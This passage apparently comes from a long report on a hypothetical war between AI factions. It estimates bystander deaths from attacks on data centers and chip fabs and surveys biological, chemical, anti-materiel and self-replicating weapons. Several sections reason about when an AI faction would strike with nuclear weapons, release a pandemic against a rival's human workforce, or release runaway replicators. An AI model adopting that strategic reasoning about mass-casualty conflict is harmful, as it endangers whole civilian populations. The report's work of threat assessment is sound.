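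A small vault that only stored a copy of a faction's weights would need hardly any electricity, and a power cut would not destroy the copy. The faction could be revived from it after a defeat, so an attacker that wanted to eliminate its rival permanently might consider a nuclear strike on the vault. This would make sense only if the attacker knew where the vault was and believed it held the last copy, and the attacker would rarely have good evidence of either.

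The escalation argument is therefore strongest for a large vault with its own power and well-protected cooling, especially if the attacker needs to destroy it quickly. In most other cases, cutting the supplies looks cheaper and safer for the attacker. It would also kill far fewer people than a nuclear weapon, though a city sharing a substation with the vault would lose power too.

### Does dispersal protect people?

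A faction that spreads its compute across ten equal sites loses only a tenth of it when one stops, so a rival gains less from any single attack and may decide that none is worthwhile. Dispersal also lets the owner leave the sites above ground, where a small warhead is enough to disable them. This seems better for people living nearby than a single vault that only a nuclear weapon could destroy.

Spreading computing across more sites also puts more people near a target. The original Emirati campus would have covered 26 square kilometers, about the area in which a 100-kiloton air burst wrecks light steel buildings, so one such weapon might have destroyed most of it. An attacker that used a 100-kiloton weapon on each of ten scattered sites would wreck ten times the area. Total casualties would be lower only if the population density around those sites averaged less than a tenth of that around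 the campus.

Using smaller bombs on smaller sites would not cancel the effect. Ten 10-kiloton bombs wreck about 2.15 times the area of one 100-kiloton bomb with the same total yield, because small bombs waste a smaller share of their energy on overkill near the center.

If the attacker used drones instead, the main danger to people nearby would again be damage to utilities. Dispersing the computing across many sites could increase that danger, because each site needs its own grid connection and cooling. An owner might also find it easier to connect small sites near existing substations, which tend to be near towns.

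The Emirates are mostly flat desert, and the mountains officials are considering for the most sensitive sites are in Ras Al Khaimah and Fujairah, in the north and northeast. People there now live far from the original campus, but building in those mountains would put them near the targets that take the largest weapons to destroy.

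## Who lives near data centers and chip factories

The number of bystanders killed in an attack depends on the weapon and on how many people live near the target. The best data on this are from the United States. According to Pew Research Center's *Most new data centers in the U.S. are coming to rural areas* (2026), 38% of Americans, or about 130 million people, live within five miles (8 kilometers) of a data center. By the scaled Nagasaki figures, a 100-kiloton air burst could kill people that far away, but only about 1% of those living more than 4.3 kilometers from the burst.

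Most of the 130 million don't live near anything an AI faction would value highly. The country has more than 3,000 data centers, but most run websites, banking and office software on ordinary processors. A war over compute would center on the much smaller number of sites with large stocks of AI chips.

### Counting the neighbors

Pew classifies 87% of existing American data centers as urban. NYU Tandon's *Inside the Urban Machine* puts 97.5% of 4,283 data centers in or around cities, but it uses a looser definition that covers all official metropolitan and micropolitan areas. These areas consist of whole counties, so a site among fields can count as part of a city.

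Hampton and Nost (2025), in *Communities Close to EPA-Regulated Data Centers Face Heightened Air Pollution*, counted about 4 million people within one mile of 550 data centers that have environmental permits, or about 7,300 people per site. These sites are just under a tenth of the national total, but multiplying the 4 million by ten to estimate a national figure would count many people several times, because nine in ten data centers are within five miles of another. Many schools are also close to data centers, according to LA School Report's *Nearly 1,900 U.S. Public Schools Within a Mile of a Data Center*.

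Northern Virginia has 13% of the world's reported data-center capacity, according to *Data Centers in Virginia* (2024), a study by JLARC, the state legislature's audit agency. About half of Virginia's industry is in Loudoun County. Across the state, 29% of data-center properties are within 200 feet (about 60 meters) of land zoned for homes. The share is 24% in Loudoun and 55% in neighboring Fairfax County, which has fewer sites, according to FFXnow's *Fairfax County leads state in data centers near residential neighborhoods*. JLARC measured between property lines, so the buildings themselves are farther apart.

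Most of the biggest AI sites are outside Virginia. Epoch AI tracks 99 AI data centers whose computers can draw 15.7 gigawatts in total, and the five largest account for 28% of that. Seven of the 99 are in Virginia and 15 are in Texas. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimated in September 2026 that the 86 sites it then covered held 44% of the world's AI compute, so most of it was at sites the database didn't cover.

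The largest site on Epoch AI's list is SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, which can draw about 1,246 megawatts. Mississippi Free Press reports that one family's home is a few hundred yards away. The gas turbines that power the site are less than two miles from that home, across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. *Temporary gas turbines powering a US AI data center* (Qiang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used satellite data to map where the turbines had raised nitrogen dioxide pollution. About 116,100 people live in that area, including 30,100 children. The increase in pollution falls by half within about 4 kilometers of the turbines, so most of these people probably live within several kilometers. The area isn't a circle, so this count doesn't show exactly how many people an explosion would reach.

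Scientific American cites a coalition that found at least 10 schools, three daycares and 27 churches within two miles of the turbines, but Earthjustice's *The Battle to Stop the AI Industry’s Illegal Pollution* counts six schools within the same distance.

The Gulf sites differ in how many people live nearby. Bahrain has about 1.6 million people on less than 800 square kilometers, so no data center there can be far from homes. The first phase of the Emirati AI campus is in the desert outside Abu Dhabi, where troops at the nearby air base may be the largest group of neighbors.

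### Why data centers cluster near cities

Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers in a thousandth of a second, and they usually pass through equipment that adds further delay. The delay matters for services such as financial transactions, so companies put data centers near their customers.

Cloud companies also keep sites close together to shorten the delay in sending data between them. Amazon, for example, keeps the zones of each cloud region within 100 kilometers of one another. A bank can record a transaction in two zones before confirming it, and the fiber adds only about a millisecond. If the zones were 2,000 kilometers apart, each confirmation would take at least 20 milliseconds. A cloud region therefore usually surrounds one metropolitan area, and one attack could reach several of its sites.

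Northern Virginia's data-center cluster began with companies that processed data for the federal government. An internet exchange point, where networks connect to one another, attracted telecommunications firms in the 1990s. Companies that came later wanted to be close to the existing data centers, and the area built up a workforce of technicians and builders who specialize in them. Virginia also exempted data-center equipment from sales tax in 2010.

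NYU Tandon researchers found that local generating capacity was the strongest predictor of where data centers are. Closed coal plants near cities attract data centers because their grid connections remain. A separate study compared each of 212 data centers with four similar neighborhoods that had none. *Study Reveals What Makes Your Community a Magnet for Data Centers* (Edwards, 2026) reports that neighborhoods with extensive fiber networks had nearly three times the odds of having a data center, and that those near substations or major roads were also more likely to have one. These are correlations, and some of the fiber may have come after the data centers.

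### Why the largest AI sites are moving away

The chips in a training run need fast links to each other, but not to the model's future users. JLARC notes that training can therefore take place far from established markets. A chatbot can also run fairly far from its users, because someone who waits several seconds for an answer won't notice another 20 milliseconds. That delay might matter to a faction that steered robots or drones from a data center, and could give it a reason to keep some compute near the fighting.

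Large campuses also need a lot of land and power. Data Center Frontier's *The Rural Data Center Boom Comes Into Focus* says developers now care more about how quickly they can get power than how close they are to fiber. West Texas, which is thinly populated and rich in energy, has the fastest data-center growth in the country, according to Straight Arrow's *What satellite images of the night sky say about the economic impact*. Local opposition also pushes developers toward thinly populated areas. Over 70% of Americans oppose a data center near them, according to a Gallup poll cited by Fortune (2026).

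Pew found that 67% of planned American data centers are in rural areas, so developers are already doing part of what proposals to site data centers away from cities call for. But rural sites aren't always isolated. KQ2 reports that the median rural data center is about four miles from a major transmission line, and those lines also supply towns.

Larger sites might also attract larger weapons. A faction might use a drone against a small suburban site but consider a nuclear weapon against a campus with a large share of its rival's chips. Microsoft's planned Fairwater campus in Wisconsin would have about 2,263 megawatts of computing power by 2028, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). Moving sites to the countryside would still save lives in most cases, but deaths would fall proportionally less than the number of neighbors.

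Industry representatives told JLARC that a 250,000-square-foot data center may have about 50 full-time workers once it is running, but around 1,500 at the height of construction. If a war began during a building boom, construction workers could be the largest group at risk.

### Chip factories are harder to move

Developers can turn empty land into a large AI data center in under two years, according to Epoch AI. A chip factory takes longer, at least in places that don't already have several. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes around 90% of the world's most advanced chips, announced a factory in Arizona in May 2020 and began large-scale production there in late 2024. A chip factory needs hundreds of kinds of machines, very pure chemicals and thousands of workers. Most of TSMC's advanced production remains in a few Taiwanese cities, including Hsinchu and Tainan.

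Hsinchu has about 450,000 people, roughly 4,400 per square kilometer, and its main science park is partly inside the city. Companies in the park employ well over 100,000 people, many of whom commute from outside the city, so a count of residents leaves out part of the daytime population. Tainan's science park is north of the city center. The three districts around it have roughly 900 residents per square kilometer, about a fifth of Hsinchu's density.

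A faction that lost one of its data centers could move the work to another, but replacing a leading chip factory might take years. A rival therefore has unusually strong reasons to attack these factories, which endangers the people who live nearby, and the owner can't lower the risk by spreading production across dozens of sites.

An attacker might still avoid a large weapon for two reasons. First, both factions may need chips from the same fabs, in which case each would rather capture them intact and keep the engineers alive. Second, fabs are easy to disrupt, so a small weapon could be enough to delay production. In January 2025, an earthquake near Tainan cost TSMC about 5.3 billion Taiwan dollars (roughly $160 million), much of it in ruined wafers, even though the factories stayed standing. An attacker that wanted to end production for years would have more reason to destroy the whole complex.

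### Toxic gases at fabs

Chip factories use some very poisonous gases. Arsine and phosphine supply the arsenic and phosphorus that change how silicon conducts electricity, and arsine destroys red blood cells. Silane, another common gas, can catch fire on contact with air. The factories also use chlorine, ammonia and hydrogen fluoride. Hydrogen fluoride burns the lungs and, once absorbed, can disturb the heart's rhythm.

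Fabs usually keep the most poisonous gases in small cylinders, inside ventilated cabinets with leak detectors and automatic valves. Many modern arsine and phosphine cylinders hold the gas below atmospheric pressure, so a leak tends to draw air in rather than let gas out. These protections work well in ordinary accidents, but they depend on an intact building, and some need electricity.

The worst industrial gas disaster happened in December 1984, when about 40 tons of methyl isocyanate escaped from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed several thousand people within days. A disaster on that scale seems unlikely at a fab because it normally has far less than 40 tons of arsine or phosphine.

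Hydrogen fluoride may be a greater danger to neighbors, because the chemical industry handles it by the ton. In September 2012, about eight tons leaked from a chemical plant in Gumi, a South Korean electronics center. The leak killed five workers, led thousands of people to seek medical treatment, and damaged crops and livestock over a wide area. Suppliers' plants and the trucks that serve a fab might therefore endanger more people than the gas cabinets inside it.

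### Three sites compared

Population density gives a rough estimate of how many people an attack could reach. The table compares Ashburn, the center of Loudoun County's data-center cluster, with the Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, and the science park in Hsinchu. Abilene has about 130,000 residents, but the campus is at the edge of the city, so the table uses the average density of the surrounding county.

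The nuclear rows use the 100-kiloton air burst from the earlier example, which would collapse houses within 3.8 kilometers and could burn bare skin severely within 3 to 4.5 kilometers. The last row is for a drone carrying 50 kilograms of explosive. By the cube-root law, that drone would collapse houses out to

3.8 km × (50 kg / 100,000,000 kg)^(1/3) ≈ 30 meters.

This is probably too high, because the pressure from a small explosion lasts a much shorter time.

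| | Ashburn | Abilene campus | Hsinchu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residents per square kilometer | 1,000 | 60 | 4,400 |
| Living where a 100-kiloton burst collapses houses | 45,000 | 2,700 | 200,000 |
| Living where it could burn bare skin severely | 28,000–64,000 | 1,700–3,800 | 120,000–280,000 |
| Estimated deaths from the burst | 26,000 | 1,600 | 110,000 |
| Living where a 50-kilogram warhead collapses houses | 3 | Fewer than 1 | 12 |

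The choice of weapon matters far more than the choice of site. Replacing the nuclear weapon with a drone cuts the number of people whose homes would collapse by a factor of about 16,000, while moving the target from Hsinchu to Abilene cuts it by about 70. The drone figures assume that people live evenly across the area, including on the target. In practice, a drone that hit the server hall would endanger the staff and perhaps injure neighbors with flying glass. It would be more likely to kill residents if it missed and hit a house.

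The Abilene estimates could be several times too low, because the nuclear blast may reach part of the city. They also leave out construction crews. Two buildings under construction at once, with about 1,500 workers each, would put about 3,000 people on the site, more than the 2,700 residents whose houses would collapse.

In Hsinchu, escaping chemicals could spread well beyond the 30 meters in the table, so they might be the main danger to neighbors after a small attack. They would add little to the toll of around 110,000 from a nuclear burst.

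### People who live farther away

Counts of neighbors leave out people who depend on a site from far away. In October 2025, a software fault in Amazon's Northern Virginia region disrupted banking apps and other services as far away as Britain for much of a day. An attack that destroyed the same sites would affect many of the same people for much longer, unless their providers had copies of their systems elsewhere. Losing Taiwan's fabs would affect even more people, because hospitals, power companies and carmakers need new chips. Stockpiles and older equipment would delay the harm.

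People on the same power grid are also at risk, even if the attack doesn't damage the grid. In July 2024, a fault on a power line made about 60 data centers in Northern Virginia switch to backup power at nearly the same time. Demand fell by about 1,500 megawatts, and grid operators had to cut generation to control the voltage. Nobody lost power, but a larger sudden drop could cause a blackout.

Pollution can reach people farther away than an explosion can. Qiang and colleagues estimate that the turbines at Southaven cause about 4.4 early deaths a year through fine particles that form as the exhaust travels. They estimate that only half of these deaths are within 150 kilometers and that more than 80% are outside Mississippi, the state that authorized the turbines. The estimate depends on the model, and a second model gave six deaths, also mostly outside the state.

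Backup generators could add to the pollution in a long war. JLARC found that data centers' diesel generators produce less than 4% of Northern Virginia's nitrogen oxide emissions, mainly because they hardly ever run. If the grid failed and fuel deliveries continued, thousands of them could run for weeks, many close to homes whose residents had no power to filter the air. The increase in deaths would still be small compared with the deaths from the fallout of a nuclear ground burst.

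## Biological and chemical agents, and agents that attack materials

Unlike an explosion, a pathogen or nerve agent could kill the people at a data center and leave every machine running. It could still weaken an AI faction, because today's AI systems depend on human workers. Other agents damage the equipment itself. Most of these were only proposed, and the clearest case of use in war is a fine conducting thread that short-circuits power equipment.

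### Why germs and nerve agents don't stop computers

Viruses multiply by taking over living cells, and harmful bacteria grow in living tissue or release toxins that damage it, so neither can infect a computer chip, which has no cells. Nerve agents block an enzyme that muscles need to relax after a nerve signal, so the victim's muscles seize up and breathing stops. Computers don't rely on that enzyme, so a server in a contaminated room would keep working until it needed a repair, which would be dangerous for people to make.

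Contamination can still close a building. In 2001, letters containing bacterial spores killed five people in the United States and closed a large mail-sorting center in Washington for about two years, though the spores did not damage its machines. A contaminated data center could run for a while without staff, but its pumps, fans and drives would fail one by one with nobody to replace them. Decontamination chemicals might harm the servers more than the spores would.

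### The human-workforce exception

Cotra guesses that tens of millions of people sustain today's AIs. A disease that killed or frightened away enough of these people could cripple a faction without damaging its chips. It could also weaken the soldiers and governments on that faction's side.

Human governments have a strong reason to avoid biological weapons, because a disease may spread to their own troops and cities. When Richard Nixon ended the American biological weapons program in 1969, he said these weapons had "massive, unpredictable and potentially uncontrollable consequences." A faction run entirely by machines could not catch the disease it released, so it would have much less reason to hold back.

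A faction that released a biological agent would also endanger any human workers it needed itself. Two factions that buy chips from the same factories depend on many of the same engineers, so an epidemic among those engineers would harm both. A chemical agent stays closer to where it is released, so it is less likely to harm the attacker's own workers. But it would affect only one site, and the rival could move its work to another.

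Disease also takes days or weeks to sicken people, so it is poorly suited to a war that might be decided in a few days. Essential industries can keep operating through a fairly serious epidemic. Covid-19 killed roughly 1% or less of the people it infected in most countries, and power grids kept running. In the spring of 2020, New York's grid operator had about three dozen control-room staff live on site so that they wouldn't catch it. It would be harder to keep working through a much deadlier disease, partly because people would refuse to come to work.

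A faction might also lose more from the reaction to the deaths than it gained from them. Governments that had stayed out of the war would have a strong reason to join the other side, and the faction's human allies might desert it.

A disease that spreads worldwide is probably the worst weapon in this report for bystanders, apart from large-scale nuclear war. If 40 million people sustained a rival's AIs and the disease killed at random, it would kill about 200 other people for each of those workers. Even the bombing of workers' homes in the Second World War was more selective.

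### Emulated minds, and when the exception lapses

Some early writing about conflict between digital minds concerned brain emulations, or "ems", which are hypothetical computer copies of particular human brains. Economist Robin Hanson's *The Age of Em* (2016) describes an economy run by ems and includes war among its topics. Reason's review of the book, *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, raises the possibility of conflict between competing em cities. The humans in Hanson's scenario live far from those cities, mostly in comfortable retirement on their investments, according to a passage quoted by Econlib (2016).

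If two such cities fought, an epidemic would kill the retired humans but leave both workforces unharmed. The reviewer at Econlib objects to Hanson's calling these people marginalized, since they are fabulously wealthy and ultimately in charge. An attacker who agreed with the reviewer might threaten them to make a city surrender. This motive would outlast the workforce exception, but it would require the ems to obey their owners in a war.

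Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) argue in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* that emulation is comparatively safe if computer security is good enough to enforce property rights over computing time, but more likely to destabilize relations between countries if computing time is easy to steal. Their argument applies well to a war between AI factions, since an attacker that can steal a rival's compute has much less reason to kill the people who maintain it.

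They also thought emulation would be safer if it came sooner, because slower processors would make its effects more gradual. The workforce exception complicates this a little, because a gradual change would give people more time to adapt but also lengthen the period in which some machines no longer need people and others still do.

The exception ends once robots can do the work. It would probably weaken well before then, because a small workforce is easier to protect. A few hundred people could live in sealed quarters beside the machines, whereas nobody could isolate tens of millions for a year. But if only a few hundred people had the necessary skills, losing them would be a disaster for the faction.

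The most dangerous situation would be one in which a faction stopped needing people well before its rival did. It could then release a disease that seriously harmed the rival but did little harm to itself. How likely this is depends on how quickly robots spread, on which Cotra and Lee disagree by decades, and on whether one faction can keep the robots to itself. A rival that could copy the designs might also stop needing people within a few years, but the disease would go on killing people after that.

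### Chemicals that attack equipment

An anti-materiel agent is a chemical, microbe or material meant to degrade or disable equipment. According to the National Academies' 2003 report *An Assessment of Non-Lethal Weapons Science and Technology*, the US Army supported exploratory work on such chemicals for decades. The table lists the main kinds of agent.

| Agent | Effect on equipment | Direct danger to people |
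|---|---|---|
| Embrittling chemicals | Metal cracks under loads it would normally bear | Structures or vehicles may fail with people in them |
| Corrosives | Eat away metal and other materials | Burn skin, eyes and lungs |
| Foams | Block openings or glue barriers in place | Can smother someone |
| Fuel and lubricant contaminants | Engines stall or wear out | Some are toxic; vehicles may stop suddenly |
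| Microbes | Slowly break down fuel, plastics or coatings | Varies with the microbe; it may spread |

American marines covering the withdrawal of United Nations troops from Somalia in 1995 used sticky foam as a barrier against people. To work as a weapon against a computing site, foam would have to reach the machines, and an attacker that could get that close would have simpler ways to stop them.

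The Army's main chemical program ended after countries adopted the Chemical Weapons Convention in the early 1990s, and specific details remain classified. At a military conference in 2000, participants reviewed 45 technologies for non-lethal weapons and picked 12 for development. These included rigid foams and slippery materials that stop vehicles from gripping the road, but no corrosives, embrittling chemicals or microbes.

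The National Research Council, which carried out the 2003 study for the academies, was more hopeful about chemicals that stop vehicles. It thought they had high potential, but it considered getting the chemical into a moving vehicle's engine an unsolved problem. Its short list of research priorities included chemicals for controlling crowds and microwave weapons for stopping vehicles, but not chemicals against equipment. It also found the effectiveness of non-lethal weapons in general "poorly understood in almost every dimension."

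Boyd (2002) reports in *Report Calls for Development of Nonlethal Weapons* that the council wanted the military to give these weapons a higher priority. The Pentagon office in charge of them had an annual budget of only $17–25 million at the time, so low spending may partly explain the limited results.

### Microbes that eat fuel and plastic

In May 2002 the Sunshine Project, a campaign group, published two proposals from American military laboratories for engineered microbes that would attack equipment. Its *US Push For Offensive Biological Weapons* (2002) dates the proposals to 1997 and attributes them to the Naval Research Laboratory and the Air Force's Armstrong Laboratory. Possible targets included road and runway surfaces, metal parts, coatings, lubricants and fuel. CounterPunch's *Documents Prove Pentagon Violated Bioweapons Act* (2002) describes a third proposal, from the Idaho National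 Engineering Laboratory.

The Air Force proposal called the uses of the technology "limitless" and said scientists could engineer catalysts to destroy any war material they chose. The proposals were requests for money, so they show what the laboratories hoped to do rather than what they could do. The proposals also acknowledged that friendly equipment would need "vaccinations" against the microbes.

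The Pentagon's non-lethal weapons office said it had no such work under way and had rejected the proposals, which it described as unsolicited. But it had passed them to the National Academies for the study that became the 2003 report. Edward Hammond of the Sunshine Project suspected that the office wanted approval to proceed. A spokesman replied that the office had sent everything it had, including many ideas that nobody would ever act on, according to Government Executive's *Pentagon denies developing bioweapons that attack machines* (2002). None of the 2003 report's principal findings dealt with microbes.

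Natural corrosion gives a rough idea of how fast microbes that attack steel could work. Bare steel in seawater typically loses about a tenth of a millimeter a year. Where bacteria speed up corrosion, as on some harbor pilings, it can lose a millimeter a year or more. At a millimeter a year, a plate 10 millimeters thick would last about ten years. An engineered microbe that worked a hundred times faster would still need about five weeks to corrode through it, and no public test seems to have shown anything close to that speed.

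Plastics also break down slowly. In 2016 Japanese scientists reported a natural bacterium that could digest the plastic in drink bottles, but it took about six weeks to consume a thin film. The circuit boards and cable insulation in a data center are made of other plastics, and microbes need water to grow, which a server hall doesn't normally provide.

Fuel is a more realistic concern because microbes already grow in diesel tanks that contain a little water, and the growth clogs filters. Data centers and hospitals with backup generators therefore test and clean their stored fuel. Deliberate contamination might make generators fail during a blackout. But an owner who checks the fuel would have weeks to notice, and a drone could disable the same generators in one night.

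### Carbon fibers and power grids

Armies have used one anti-materiel weapon with clear success. It scatters fine conducting threads over the outdoor equipment at a power station or substation. The threads short-circuit the equipment, and the grid's protective switches cut the power. Most of the equipment can work again once crews clear the threads, although a severe short circuit can damage it.

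The United States used these weapons in the opening days of the 1991 Gulf War. They are often credited with shutting down 85% of Iraq's electricity supply, but the coalition also bombed power stations with explosives, and it is hard to separate the effects. The effect was clearer in Serbia, where lights went out across about 70% of the country on May 2, 1999, after American aircraft dropped the threads on the grid during NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia. The Serbs took about 15 hours to remove the threads, according to StrategyPage's *Warplanes* (2000). The Americans repeated the attack five days later to set back the repairs.

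On March 22, 2003, three American cruise missiles with the same kind of payload hit a large transformer station at Nasiriyah in southern Iraq. Human Rights Watch reported that the power was out for thirty days after strikes on two transformer facilities in the area, and expected such attacks to cause civilians serious long-term harm. The invasion under way around the city may have delayed repairs. The Kyiv Independent dates a thirty-day blackout to the 1991 war instead, probably by mistake.

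Most large data centers have enough backup fuel to last through a 15-hour outage like Serbia's first one, as does a well-prepared hospital, but neither could last thirty days without deliveries. A faction that wanted a longer outage would have to keep attacking or prevent repairs, and people on the same grid would be without power for as long as its rival was.

The direct danger to people seems small, since the threads don't explode. The Village Voice wrote that the weapon's harmlessness was "still a matter for debate" because the Pentagon would say little about it. Fine fibers can irritate the skin and lungs, and a live wire tangled in them could electrocute someone.

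An AI faction might like this weapon for the same reason the Americans did. It stops a power supply without wrecking it, so whoever takes the site can soon turn the power back on. Unlike a region-wide electromagnetic pulse, it doesn't need a nuclear explosion. The technology is spreading, too. The Kyiv Independent's article covered a new Chinese version that appeared in June 2025.

### What the treaties cover

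The law treats microbes more strictly than chemicals when the target is equipment. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans biological agents that have no peaceful or protective justification, whatever their target. Some experts therefore read it as covering microbes that harm only machines, and a US Navy legal review concluded the same in 1997, according to Government Executive.

American law is more explicit. The Biological Weapons Anti-Terrorism Act of 1989 makes it a crime, punishable by up to life in prison, to develop a biological agent for use as a weapon, and it defines such agents to include microbes that can damage equipment or materials. Hammond's claim that the proposed research would have been illegal therefore looks strong, though writing a proposal is different from carrying it out.

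The Chemical Weapons Convention defines toxic chemicals as those that harm people or animals through their action on living processes, so a chemical that only makes metal brittle may fall outside the definition. Under a Marine Corps legal interpretation cited by the National Academies, chemicals appear to be allowable against equipment in certain circumstances, and chemicals with no inherent toxic effect also appear to be allowable. A toxic corrosive would be harder to defend because a government would have to show that it was relying on the corrosion and not the poisoning. Neither this convention nor the Biological Weapons Convention covers carbon fibers.

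These treaties bind governments. An AI faction could ignore them, but they may still limit what it can get. The international inspectors who enforce the Chemical Weapons Convention confirmed in 2023 that governments had destroyed all the chemical weapons they had declared, so there are no declared stockpiles left for a faction to seize. The biological convention has no inspectors, and it is much harder to know whether every country has complied.

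### Harm that spreads beyond the target

The best-known case of a chemical that harmed people it wasn't aimed at is Agent Orange, one of six herbicides that American forces sprayed during the Vietnam War to kill plants that gave the enemy cover and food. From 1961 to 1971, aircraft sprayed about 64 million liters of herbicide on forests and 8 million on farmland. Agent Orange contained traces of dioxin, a highly toxic by-product of its manufacture. The National Academies put the total dioxin at almost 240 pounds (about 109 kilograms), or about 1.5 milligrams per liter of herbicide. Vietnam and the United States still disagree about how many people Agent Orange harmed, but the American government now compensates veterans for many diseases linked to it.

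Chemicals that attack equipment could do similar harm through impurities, residues or overuse. Many corrosives also injure people directly, as hydrogen fluoride did when it leaked at Gumi. A chemical that drifted into a river or settled on fields could affect people far from the target, and a faction at war would have little reason to clean it up.

A microbe that ate fuel or cable insulation could spread beyond its target because it multiplies. It would find the same materials in hospitals, water plants and homes, and nobody could recall it. Self-replicating machines would pose a similar problem. However, a microbe that grows fast in a laboratory often does badly outdoors, where it has to find water and compete with other microbes. Oil-eating bacteria already live all over the world, yet most stored fuel remains usable. Uncontrolled spread therefore seems unlikely, but whoever released the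 microbe could not reliably test this beforehand.

Machines can't catch a human disease, but a microbe that eats the metal, plastic or fuel in them could destroy the attacker's equipment as readily as its rival's. A faction that relied entirely on machines would have the most to lose from releasing such a microbe.

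## Self-replicating weapons

Self-replicating machines could spread like an engineered microbe, and people have imagined them at two scales. One is a molecular machine about the size of a bacterium that would build copies of itself from whatever it landed on. The other is an industry in which robots build more robots, the factories and power plants they need, and weapons such as drones. Self-copying software such as NotPetya, by contrast, only spreads to computers that already exist.

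### Drexler's warning about molecular machines

The physicist Freeman Dyson raised concerns about self-reproducing machines in a 1972 lecture, according to Freitas and Merkle's *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (2004). The engineer K. Eric Drexler, who popularized the idea of building things molecule by molecule, gave the best-known warning in his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*. He wrote that artificial "bacteria" could outcompete real ones, spread like pollen and "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days," which became known as the gray goo problem.

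By 2004 Drexler thought self-replicating devices were unnecessary. He and Chris Phoenix of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology argued that molecular manufacturing could be safe because its machines need "no ability to move about, use natural resources, or undergo incremental mutation," according to the abstract quoted by Boing Boing (2004). In *You have been 'grey gooed'* (2004), Drexler added that systems that don't copy themselves are simpler and more efficient. He and Phoenix also doubted that a replicator could eat everything, because natural chemicals vary too much, a point University of Toronto Magazine illustrates with a dandelion and a lion.

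Drexler still thought runaway replicators were possible in principle, though nobody could build them with the tools of 2004. His argument shows that a manufacturer has little reason to want one. An attacker might want one because it spreads, but could instead mass-produce small devices that don't copy themselves, and would then know how many it had released.

### Freitas's limits on a runaway replicator

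In *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (2000), nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas estimated how fast replicators that feed on living matter could consume the biosphere. He put the smallest plausible replicator at about 70 million atoms and its fastest copying time at about 100 seconds, compared with 15 to 20 minutes for the fastest bacteria. If nothing else slowed it, one such machine could have enough descendants within two or three hours to use up the carbon in every living thing.

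Travel time would slow the spread of replicators, because wind would take about a month to carry them around the world from a single starting point. Freitas doesn't think this alone would prevent a fast spread, but the designs he examined also need more sulfur than living things contain, which could make copying up to 41 times slower.

Waste heat is a tighter limit. Following Drexler, Freitas assumes that turning living matter into machines would release about 100 megajoules of heat per kilogram of product. He puts the mass of all life at about 5 × 10¹⁵ kilograms. In his simplified model, an Earth 4°C warmer would radiate about 10¹⁶ watts more into space. If the replicators released heat at that rate, converting all of that mass would take

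(10⁸ J/kg × 5 × 10¹⁵ kg) / 10¹⁶ W = 5 × 10⁷ seconds,

or about 19 months. Freitas gives about 20.

Freitas's estimate of twenty months is for 4°C of warming, which he chose because he thought climate monitoring would notice that much immediately. By his figures, replicators that heated the planet to 27°C could finish in a few months but would be easier to detect. Replicators that spread too slowly to cause noticeable warming would need many years, and plants might grow back in that time. To outpace the regrowth, they would have to destroy between 0.4% and 10% of the world's living matter each year.

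The result depends heavily on how much heat the machines waste. Drexler thought that 0.1 megajoules per kilogram might be possible in theory, and at that efficiency the machines could spread in about 14 hours with the same 4°C of warming. Freitas knew of no design that came close, and machines able to digest many kinds of living matter would probably be among the least efficient.

Freitas also assumed that defenders would be watching and could respond in time. His proposed defense included swarms of machines that would inspect living cells for intruders. In the mailing-list post *Re: Freitas on Gray Goo*, Yudkowsky (2000) quoted Hal Finney's objection that this defense would be among the most sophisticated nanotechnology imaginable, while the replicators it was meant to stop were less efficient than green plants. Gray goo could therefore arrive long before the defense did. Freitas and Merkle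 later thought effective countermeasures were feasible but would take significant effort. A war could make defense harder, because factions might destroy the satellites and laboratories that would detect the replicators' spread.

Bacteria copy themselves using material from their surroundings, so microscopic self-replication is possible. Nobody has built a machine that can do this by consuming many kinds of living things, and Freitas thought one was highly unlikely to arise by accident. An AI faction might try to build one deliberately, but whether it could succeed is an open question.

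### Why life could be easier to eat than computers

Many proposed molecular machines would be made largely of diamond-like carbon. Carbon makes up about 23% of living matter by weight, but only about 0.032% of the Earth's crust. Living matter would also supply the energy to build the machines, so Freitas compares it to a valuable ore. Replicators that consumed rock would have to get their energy mostly from sunlight. He estimates that they would need about 2.6 years to match the mass of living things, even if they covered all the world's land.

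A server contains some energy-rich plastic, but most of its weight is metal, which supplies almost no carbon. A one-gigawatt data center might have 10,000 racks weighing about 1.5 tonnes each, or 15,000 tonnes. At Freitas's average of 10 kilograms of living matter per square meter of land, the area within five kilometers of the data center holds about 785,000 tonnes, more than 50 times the weight of the racks. A carbon-eating replicator released against the data center could therefore multiply more in the surrounding fields and woods, and it could harm residents directly and destroy their crops. It would have much less to consume in a desert.

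A replicator that consumed only one material would be more selective. Freitas thought the greatest near-term risk might come from simple devices that fed on a uniform, energy-rich material such as tire rubber, asphalt or wire insulation. These might damage machines without harming living tissue, but people could still lose electricity and transport.

### Losing control of a replicator

A faction could not easily recall a replicator that carried its own instructions. The replicator might never receive an order to stop, and copying errors could produce variants in which its built-in limits no longer worked. It could also attack the crops that fed the faction's workers, or the faction's own cables and circuit boards, as a microbe that eats equipment could.

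Designers could make the replicators depend on outside instructions. Freitas cites a "broadcast architecture," in which a central source sends instructions to the machines. They would stop copying if the signal stopped, so a rival could defend itself by jamming the signal. Without that dependence, though, the attacker might not be able to stop the replicators itself.

The risk of losing control of replicators therefore gives a faction a strong selfish reason not to release them, especially if it expects to win by other means. This reason is weaker for a faction that is about to be destroyed.

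### Factories that build more factories

An industry in which robots build robots does not require molecular machines. Factories already use robots to make parts for other robots, and industrial arms have been stronger and more precise than human arms for decades. But nobody has shown that a complete supply chain, from the mine to the finished robot, can run and expand without people.

If a stock doubles every T months, then after t months it has grown by a factor of

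2^(t/T).

Ten doublings multiply a stock of weapons by 1,024. This takes ten years if the stock doubles every year and ten months if it doubles every month. If a faction started by making a million small drones a year and doubled production annually, after a decade it would be making about a billion a year.

An attack also achieves less against an industry that doubles quickly. A faction that lost 90% of its factories would need about 3.3 doublings to recover. That would take more than three years if its industry doubled annually, but little more than three months if it doubled monthly. This assumes that the surviving tenth includes every kind of factory the industry needs. If an attack destroyed the only plant that made a particular chip, production might stop no matter how many other factories survived.

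### How fast robot industry could double

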